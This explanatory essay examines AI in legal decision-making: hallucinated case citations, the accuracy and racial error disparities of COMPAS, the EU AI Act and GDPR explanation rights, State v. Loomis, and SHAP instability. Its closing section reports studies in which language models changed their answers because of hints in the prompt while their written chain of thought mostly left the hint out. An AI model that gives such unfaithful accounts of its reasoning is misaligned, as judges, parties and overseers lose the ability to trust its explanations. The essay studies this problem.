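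Whether this counts as an error depends on what judges should do. Posner and Saran think that judges are right to depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, and that a model that decides like a student is probably a worse judge than the professionals. But a losing party who had precedent on its side might well prefer the student's approach. Bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, who discusses the experiment in Norton and Rapoport (2025), describes her approach when the law compels a bad precedent as "hold my nose and do it", which is closer to GPT-4o's approach than to that of the 31 judges.

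The experiment used one case, one model and a small group of judges. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a follow-up on which state's or country's law applies to a dispute, a technical question with definite rules. The judges were inconsistent and made some factual and legal mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Together with the instability on split appeals, this suggests that models are most dependable where the rule is clear and the facts are given, and least dependable on questions that divide judges, where a judge needs the most help.

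### Why a count of fake citations is not a rate

The figure newspapers quote most often is the number of cases in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database in which the French lawyer Damien Charlotin collects decisions where a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. A few entries involve unconfirmed AI use. According to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026), the database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a slightly later figure of 2,203, 1,264 of them from 2026, for a public tracker that is probably the same one.

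The error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. For example, 2,184 bad filings would be about 0.2 percent of a million filings but about 11 percent of 20,000.

The count is also incomplete. A case enters the database only if someone notices the fake citation, the court writes about it, and Charlotin or a reader finds the decision. The most harmful fakes, those that a judge accepts and includes in a judgment, are the least likely to be recorded. Courts can also make errors with AI themselves. In October 2025, two federal judges admitted errors in orders that their staff had used it to draft (Murph (2026), in *Guardrails First*).

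A rising count also does not prove that the tools are getting worse. It would rise if more people used AI, if judges checked more citations, or if lawyers reported each other more often, even while the share of bad filings fell. National trackers have the same limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026) reports that a Canadian database listed 284 decisions by early November, and that 83 percent of the decisions examined there involved people without a lawyer. That could mean that people without a lawyer make more mistakes, or that more of them use chatbots. The counts do establish that the problem is widespread and that public sanctions since 2023 have not ended it.

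### How to measure a risk score

Risk scores can also be wrong about who will reoffend. The usual measure of how well they tell people apart is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three people who reoffended had scores of 8, 6 and 3, and two who did not had scores of 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender, and the reoffender has the higher score in all but one (3 against 5), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Criminal justice researchers often call 0.64 moderate and 0.71 strong. That scale is lenient for decisions about someone's freedom, because at 0.71 the formula still ranks almost three in ten pairs the wrong way round.

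The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all the percentages in the manual from the burglary case were doubled, so that a score of 7 meant a 90 percent chance of rearrest instead of 45 percent, the AUC would be the same. A judge who takes the percentage literally therefore also needs evidence of calibration.

### COMPAS and the lay people

COMPAS is the most studied of these scores. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it, and American courts and probation officers use it to rate a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Most independent research relies on data from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained for its 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*. In these data COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.70. If a score of 5 or more counts as a prediction of rearrest within two years, COMPAS is right about 65 percent of defendants.

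In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how well ordinary people predict whether defendants will reoffend. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, listing sex, age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Participants learned after each prediction whether it was right. On average, they were correct 62 percent of the time. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was correct 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS on the same defendants. A simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS, which can use 137 pieces of information.

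Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment for *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got similar results under the same conditions. But formulas did better than people when conditions were more like those in a court. Participants predicted less accurately when they weren't told whether each prediction had been right, and judges rarely get such feedback quickly. Formulas also made better use of longer, more detailed descriptions. So the first study is good evidence that COMPAS adds little to two simple facts, but weaker evidence that an untrained person could replace it.

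A flaw in the Broward data makes 65 percent accuracy look better than it is. Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the two-year data set left out many people who had not reoffended but kept the corresponding people who had, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 percent. After correction, COMPAS is still about 66 percent accurate. But at a reoffending rate of 36 percent, a tool that predicted no rearrest for anybody would be right 64 percent of the time. AUC is a fairer measure here because such a tool would score only 0.5.

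Later validations of other scores have found varying accuracy. A 2018 study of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record, found AUCs of around 0.65 in Kentucky. PATTERN, which helps decide which federal prisoners can earn earlier release, had higher AUCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.80 in the Justice Department's reviews. Part of the gap may come from differences in the people scored, since it is easier to rank a population that includes both elderly fraudsters and young robbers than one in which everybody has a similar record. A 2021 review of PATTERN also found that it overestimated general reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners.

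None of these figures measures what happens to decisions when judges see a score, which depends on how often they follow it.

### Equally accurate and unequally wrong

ProPublica's main finding about COMPAS was that its errors differed by race. Among defendants whom police did not rearrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those whom police did rearrest, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

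Northpointe replied that the score was fair because a rating meant the same thing for both groups. Police later rearrested 63 percent of the Black defendants rated medium or high and 59 percent of the white ones, a share called precision. Northpointe's figures and those of its critics were both correct.

A simplified example shows how that is possible. A score is used on two groups of 100 people that differ only in how many reoffend. In both groups, 60 percent of the people the score flags go on to reoffend (its precision), and it flags 60 percent of those who reoffend.

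| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged people who do not | 20 | 8 |
| Precision | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| False alarm rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

The false alarm rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags, is four times as high in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score has to flag more people to catch 60 percent of its reoffenders. With precision equal in both groups, more flags mean more mistakes, and those mistakes are spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

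Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If *p* is the reoffending rate of a group, then

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of reoffenders flagged

When two groups differ in *p*, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ, unless the score never raises a false alarm. With the Broward figures, including reoffending rates of about 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, the formula gives false alarm rates within about a point of those ProPublica reported. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Better software can reduce the conflict, but only perfect prediction or equal reoffending rates would remove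 it.

A developer could equalise the false alarm rates by setting a higher threshold for group A. A score of 7 would then count as high risk for a burglar in group B but perhaps not for one in group A with the same record. A high-risk flag would therefore mean different things in the two groups. In the United States, using race to set the threshold would also invite a constitutional challenge.

Which measure matters more depends partly on who is asking. A judge who sees a risk score of 7 wants to know how likely a man with that score is to reoffend, and precision comes closest to measuring that. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being flagged anyway. Statistics can't determine which concern should come first, and neither the AI Act nor Rule 702 specifies it.

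The arithmetic also relies on reoffending rates measured by arrests. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will catch a larger share of the offences committed there, and its residents will seem more likely to reoffend than people elsewhere who behave the same way. A score can then be perfectly calibrated to rearrest, pass every test in this section, and still overstate how much crime those residents commit.

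## What explanations the law demands

A person cannot contest a skewed risk score without some account of how it was produced. However, lawyers use "explanation" to mean several different things, and a court can be required to give one kind but not the others.

| What needs explaining | Who explains it to whom | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the tool works and what its output means | The provider to the court | AI Act, Article 13 | No general rule |
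| How the court used the tool on this person | The court to the person affected | AI Act, Article 86, and sometimes data protection law | No general right, but a few state laws such as Idaho's |
| Why the law leads to this result | The judge to the parties | The right to a reasoned judgment | Due process and procedural rules |

A judgment can give excellent legal reasons without disclosing that software wrote them. The losing party may also never see the vendor's manual, however thorough it is.

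### Instructions for the court

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's online text of the provision (*Article 13*, as of July 2026), the instructions must include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, the risks of foreseeable misuse, and the measures that help a person oversee the system.

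The judge in the deposit case might learn from these instructions how many of the tool's citations are real and that the tool does worse on handwritten claims. The judge in the burglary case would learn the rearrest rate associated with a score of 7. Neither judge would learn how the tool reached its output in their case.

The provider must describe a system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". If a drafting tool doesn't explain its drafts, its provider has no such capacity to describe. Providers must still make the output interpretable, but the provider of a risk score can do this without disclosing the table of points. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the Act's preamble, goes further, stating that deployers should understand how a system works. Recitals guide the reading of the articles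 but impose no duties.

Article 13 gives the parties no right to see the instructions. The landlord in the deposit case could probably still find them in the public EU database, where Annex VIII requires providers to enter them. The burglar could not, because the annex exempts law enforcement systems from this requirement.

### What a court owes the person affected

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people directly ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain clearly the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

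If the judge signs the draft judgment and the landlord, now ordered to pay 600 euros, asks for this explanation, the court could probably comply in a paragraph. It would say that a drafting tool summarised the file and proposed the award, that the judge compared the proposal with the photographs and the repair invoice, and that those items decided the case. The landlord would learn that software proposed the figure, which the judgment may not mention. But Article 86 doesn't entitle him to the draft, the tool's error rate, or an account of why the tool proposed 600 euros and not 400.

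A burglar in an EU country could ask the criminal court the same thing. The court would have to say how the score influenced the sentence. It might not have to mention the two points for his age, because "main elements of the decision" may mean the elements of the sentence, not of the score.

The right has other weak points. A court could reply that the judge had the draft but decided independently, so the decision was not "on the basis of" the output. Article 86 is also subject to exceptions in EU or national law, which could well include national rules on the secrecy of judges' deliberations. People can ask for an explanation only if they know the tool was used. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but that duty starts only in December 2027.

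Article 86 itself seems to have applied earlier, since 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the 2026 postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk, so anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 would have to persuade a court that a system can be high-risk before that rule applies.

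The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) does not appear to have interpreted Article 86 yet, although a district court in Sofia has asked it to do so at least three times. The Official Journal's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025) records a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the Sofia court asked whether a company must tell a consumer which algorithm calculated an automatic invoice, and whether a judge can demand the source code. In its *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025*, the CJEU rejected a second reference in the same dispute because the Sofia court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer.

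A third reference, in a lawsuit between two insurers, was still pending in August 2026. An expert had prepared a report for the court with software that he did not write and can't fully explain. The Sofia court asks, among other things, whether he must account for every calculation in the algorithm or whether it is enough that he checked the result against his professional experience. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains that courts can hardly use proprietary software if he must account for everything, because vendors won't disclose that much, but that otherwise the explanation extends only as far as the software licence permits.

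### A phone contract and a secret formula

The CJEU has said much more about explanations under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

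An Austrian court ruled that CK was entitled to a better explanation of her score, and a Vienna court asked to enforce the ruling appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert called for the personal data behind the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also called for a list of the scores the company had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

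The CJEU instead held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that a national court might accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

Such an explanation of the burglar's score could be one line saying that a man of 30 with the same record would have scored 5. His lawyer could immediately argue that youth is a reason for a shorter sentence, not a longer one. But the explanation would not show whether two points is the right weight for youth. The expert's list comes closer to allowing that check, though few defendants could use it without an expert of their own.

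Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrecy, and Austrian law, as a rule, refused access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore still receive only part of the information.

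The GDPR's right to an explanation covers few legal decisions directly. It mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU read that condition broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, but a decision by a judge who properly reviews an AI draft probably still falls outside it. When criminal courts sentence people, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR, and its right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, notes that Article 86 of the AI Act matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. So the GDPR covers a fully automated refusal, while the less detailed Article 86 covers a judgment that a person made with a tool's help.

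### Systems that change their own criteria

In *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged EU rules under which special police units compare airline passengers' data with "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The CJEU upheld a narrowed version of the rules. It held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention. It also observed that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

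Rotenberg (2022) describes the judgment as a red line for machine learning. That reading probably goes too far for court software, because the CJEU was interpreting one directive and the typical drafting tool does not learn while judges use it. The vendor trains a model, freezes it and replaces it from time to time. The remark about opacity is harder to limit to systems that keep learning, since a frozen language model can be just as difficult to follow. The concern extends to judges who use drafting tools, since Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, warns that opaque technology requires growing "blind trust" from its users as well as the people it affects.

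The judgment also requires the authorities to ensure that passengers can understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs operate, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the judgment seems to require the authorities to notify people after a confirmed match, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly required.

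### The reasons in the judgment

Article 47 also includes the right to a reasoned judgment. In *Trade Agency* (2012), the CJEU held that judgments need reasons so that defendants can see why they lost and appeal effectively. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar rule under the European Convention on Human Rights. It doesn't expect courts to answer every argument in detail, but they must do so for any argument that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), it found a violation because a Spanish appeals court had ended a tenant's lease without addressing his argument that the landlord had sued too late.

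This duty catches one kind of drafting error well. Suppose the landlord's emails show that the tenant agreed to pay for the floor, and the tool leaves them out of the draft. If the judge signs it, an appeals court can find the mistake by comparing the judgment with the file, without knowing anything about the model.

The duty helps much less when the judge has not thought through a fluent draft, because an appeals court cannot tell from the text that the reasons are not the judge's own. An honest answer under Article 86 could reveal that the judge adopted the draft unchanged. The AI Act doesn't specify what follows from that, so the landlord would have to argue under national law that the judge had not really decided the case.

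Written reasons also tend to be least detailed in the small cases where drafting tools save the most time. German civil courts may omit them from some judgments that nobody can appeal, if the parties agree. Many American small-claims courts announce a result without written reasons, so the landlord would know how much to pay but have no reasoning to analyse.

### State v. Loomis

The United States has no counterpart to Article 86. Proposed Rule 707 includes a test for unexplainable systems but would not cover sentencing, so defendants have relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The best-known decision is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

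Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he maintained that he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the prosecutors dismissed three more serious charges, but the judge could still take them into account at sentencing.

The report on Loomis's background included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). It also warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecution nevertheless cited them as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and the risk tools, which he said suggested that Loomis was "extremely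 high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge looking at the COMPAS bar charts doesn't know how the program compares a defendant with its reference population, or even which state that population comes from. Judge Horne refused the request. He said he had used the scores to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

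On appeal, Loomis made three due process claims:

- A defendant has a right to a sentence that rests on accurate information, and he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula.
- A defendant has a right to an individual sentence, and COMPAS predicts the behaviour of groups.
- COMPAS takes gender into account, which a sentencing judge may not do.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and could argue that the result was wrong. Northpointe's published guide explained that the scores depend largely on criminal history. The justices also distinguished earlier cases in which judges had relied on material withheld from the defendant, because Horne had seen no more of the COMPAS report than Loomis had.

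That reasoning protects defendants against wrong facts but not against a wrong formula. In Wisconsin, the burglar could correct a conviction that an officer had entered twice, but he could not object to the two points for his age because nobody would have told him about them. The judge would know no more than he did, which would make the hearing even, but nobody in the courtroom could say whether the score was right.

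The justices accepted that relying on a score as the deciding factor could violate due process, but found that Horne had independent reasons for Loomis's sentence. They also found that including gender makes the predictions more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender.

### Warnings in place of disclosure

The justices limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Any background report that contains the scores must also give the judge these warnings:

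- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data and identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
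- Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices cited ProPublica's analysis of race and COMPAS, which was then less than two months old. The warnings presented the dispute as unsettled, which was fair at the time, but they did not show judges how large the differences were.

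A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case argued that the warnings would probably not make judges more sceptical. The warnings don't indicate how serious each criticism is, so a judge who reads that the weights are secret still doesn't know whether to trust a score of 7 a little less or ignore it. Most judges lack the training to work that out, and judges are also under pressure to use the tools.

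The limits on use are also hard to apply. The justices allowed judges to consider a score when deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but a judge who decides that someone cannot will in many cases choose prison. Horne had used the scores to answer that question. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Only the judge in a given case can check whether they have kept to that distinction.

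Justice Shirley Abrahamson also agreed with the outcome, but objected that the justices did not understand the tool they were ruling on. At the hearing they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and had received few answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief. She wanted trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses whenever they use it, so that an appeals court would have a record to review.

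In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case, as the federal government had advised when the Court asked for its opinion. But the government also wrote that a secret formula might raise due process concerns in other circumstances, such as when a defendant couldn't see the facts entered about him or when a score set a presumptive prison term.

The *Loomis* decision contrasts oddly with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires a company that refuses to explain why CK couldn't have a 10-euro phone contract to at least show its formula to a court or authority. No judge at any level saw the weights behind Loomis's risk score, although his case led to six years in prison.

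### Open formulas and source code

Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, a 2019 statute, lets the public inspect, audit and test the documents and data that a developer used to build or validate a pretrial risk tool. If a court has considered a score from such a tool, or an expert witness has relied on one, a party to the criminal case may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. The statute, in FindLaw's text, also bars developers and users from invoking trade secrets to block discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) of records of how the tool was built and validated.

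An Idaho defendant facing a bail decision would therefore receive much of what Loomis was refused. He would see the two points added for his age and could ask for the data that justify them. The statute doesn't cover scores used only at sentencing, so it would help the burglar in the running example only if his score of 7 had also been used at his bail hearing.

Elsewhere, defendants have had to ask judges for disclosure, with varying results. The main disputes have concerned software that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the source code of one such program, TrueAllele, because the defendant had not shown that he needed it enough to overcome trade secrecy. In 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, the federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered New York City to give the defence the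 code of the city's own program. The defence's expert found that the program left some data out of its calculations without making this clear to the user.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court departed from California's approach to TrueAllele and ordered the developer to let the defence examine the code and the records of testing and bugs under a confidentiality order. The developer had argued that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The judges thought the defence should decide how to spend its time. As in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a claim of trade secrecy affected the terms of access but did not automatically bar it.

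These decisions only indirectly help a defendant who faces a risk score, because they concern evidence at trial and most rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. *Loomis* remains the more relevant precedent for scores, though it binds only Wisconsin's courts.

Source code would help the landlord even less. The code of a points formula contains the weights, so a lawyer could easily find the points for age. The code that runs a language model is mostly generic. The draft is determined by a very large set of numbers, which the developer set through training and nobody can read like a list of rules. The landlord would learn more from the instructions given to the tool, the files the judge put into it, the unedited draft, and a chance to run the same file again to see whether the tool still proposes 600 euros. Article 86 does not expressly entitle him to any of these.

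## Whether explanations show how an output was reached

An explanation given to a defendant or landlord may not be true. Jacovi and Goldberg, cited in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), distinguish plausible explanations, which look reasonable to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually did. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are particularly dangerous in law because they can make a biased or arbitrary pattern look like principled reasoning.

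A court might receive four kinds of explanation: a formula simple enough to read, an estimate made afterward of which facts affected the output, a language model's own account of its reasoning, and a set of citations and quotations to check.

### A score that anyone can add up

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a readable formula that turns nine facts into scores for missing a court hearing and for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Judges in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey, Utah and many counties elsewhere see its scores when they decide on release before trial, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the PSA.

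Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for burglary while he is awaiting trial for shoplifting. He has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, has never received a jail sentence, and missed one hearing last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for a new arrest:

| Fact | Points available | His points |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 2 |
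| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 at most | 7 |

A second table converts 7 points into a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Similar tables give him 4 out of 6 for the risk of missing court. They give him no violence flag, assuming the local list does not class burglary as violent.

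The defence lawyer can now see how each fact affected the defendant's score. If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have had 5 points and a score of 4. The pending shoplifting charge matters most and adds points to all three calculations, although no court has convicted him of it. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a charge in a deferred prosecution programme counts as pending, but a case diverted before prosecutors file charges does not. If his shoplifting case had been diverted that early, his score would fall from 5 to 3. A lawyer who knows this can check the file and correct the score at the hearing.

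The table is the whole model, so it shows exactly how each score was reached. But it doesn't explain why a pending charge is worth three points. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the points are rounded odds ratios, which measure how much each fact multiplied the odds of the outcome in past cases. The developers rounded them partly to make scoring easier. The points therefore reflect a statistical pattern, which doesn't establish whether an unproven charge should count against someone's liberty.

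### Estimating which facts mattered

Many models are too complicated to read, or belong to companies that keep them secret. After such a model makes a prediction, software can estimate how much each fact contributed to it. The most widely used method, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. SHAP treats the facts about a person as the contributors and the prediction as the gain.

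Suppose a model that uses only age and criminal record estimates the average defendant's risk at 30 percent and this defendant's at 65 percent. Given only his age, it estimates 40 percent, and given only his record, 45 percent. Adding his age raises the estimate by 10 points if it is added first and by 20 if it is added after his record, so SHAP assigns age the average, 15 points. It assigns his record 20 points, the average of 15 and 25. Together they account for the 35-point gap.

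With *d* facts, the contribution of fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)!/*d*! × [v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other facts, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the facts in S are filled in. For each fact there are 2^(*d*−1) groups, which for the 137 pieces of information available to COMPAS is more than 10⁴⁰. The software therefore tries only a sample of groups. To leave out a fact, it substitutes values from a sample of other people.

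The samples SHAP draws can change its explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model, person and prediction. In one test on credit data with a neural network, the top factor differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. On two smaller data sets, the top factor kept its place in about 96 percent of runs. The contributions barely moved, which suggests that several factors were nearly tied. A lawyer who reads only the ranking would not know about the near tie. A defendant might learn from one run that his age weighed most against him and from another that his missed hearings did, with the same score both times.

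More computing power would reduce that kind of noise, but it would not help when facts overlap, as earlier convictions and earlier prison terms tend to. A developer who trains the same kind of model twice may get one that leans on convictions and another that leans on prison terms, with equally good predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such facts can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. Averaging over 25 or more models cuts reversals in the ranking to below 1 percent, but overlapping facts are then reported as tied. Retraining made the rankings unstable in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. Caraker and colleagues argue that providers should disclose this instability in the instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act requires.

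Comparing explanations between people can mislead too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a medical example in which patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. Explanations could likewise show that being 22 raised one defendant's score and lowered another's. Both explanations can accurately describe a complicated model, but neither defendant could draw a general rule from them.

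### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against using opaque models where the stakes are high. She reasons that an approximate explanation must be wrong for some people, because one that matched the model for everyone could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90 percent of people, it is wrong for the other 10 percent, and nobody in court can tell whether the defendant is among them.

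An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the American data, so the rule "high risk because he is Black" could imitate a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. That criticism does not affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which can be made without knowing how COMPAS works.

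Opaque models also cause practical problems. The COMPAS score leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, so they may not account for it themselves. Long questionnaires make typing errors more likely. If a clerk gets 1 percent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 9 percent for the nine facts in the PSA.

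Rudin denies that courts must give up accuracy to get a model they can read. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. A model with three rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS, as did Dressel and Farid's two-fact formula. She thinks opaque scores remain in use partly because a company cannot easily charge for three rules that anybody can copy.

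Defenders of complex models can answer that simple models may match them on today's data but not on richer data. Lin, Jung and colleagues found that formulas became more accurate with longer descriptions of defendants, and a more complex model might improve more. Courts carry out hundreds of thousands of PSA assessments a year, so even a 1 percent difference in errors would affect thousands of people. Rudin accepts that some fields may need opaque models but says she has not found one that does. Her evidence at least puts the burden of proof on the seller of a complex model, who can test both kinds on the court's own past cases.

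Drafting tools are a harder problem for her argument. A points table cannot read a lease, compare photographs or write a paragraph, and nobody has built a readable model that can. But a developer can make the opaque part smaller. In the deposit case, a language model could extract the floor's age and replacement cost from the file, and a published rule could calculate the split. If a new floor costs 900 euros and the old one was ten years into a fifteen-year life, the landlord may keep 300 euros and the tenant gets 600. The judge then has two facts and one calculation to check. Deciding whether the scratches are damage or ordinary wear still requires judgment.

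### What a language model writes about its reasoning

Many language models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps read like an explanation. To test whether they are one, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with an added hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". When the model switches to B, they check whether the written steps mention the professor.

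Explanations often do not show how an output was reached. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, when a hint in the prompt influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young put 498 multiple-choice questions to twelve open-weight models, which mentioned such hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate was 53.9 percent for hints that played on a model's tendency to please, the type that most resembles a judge's question that inadvertently reveals a preferred outcome. The figures are rough, because different methods of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

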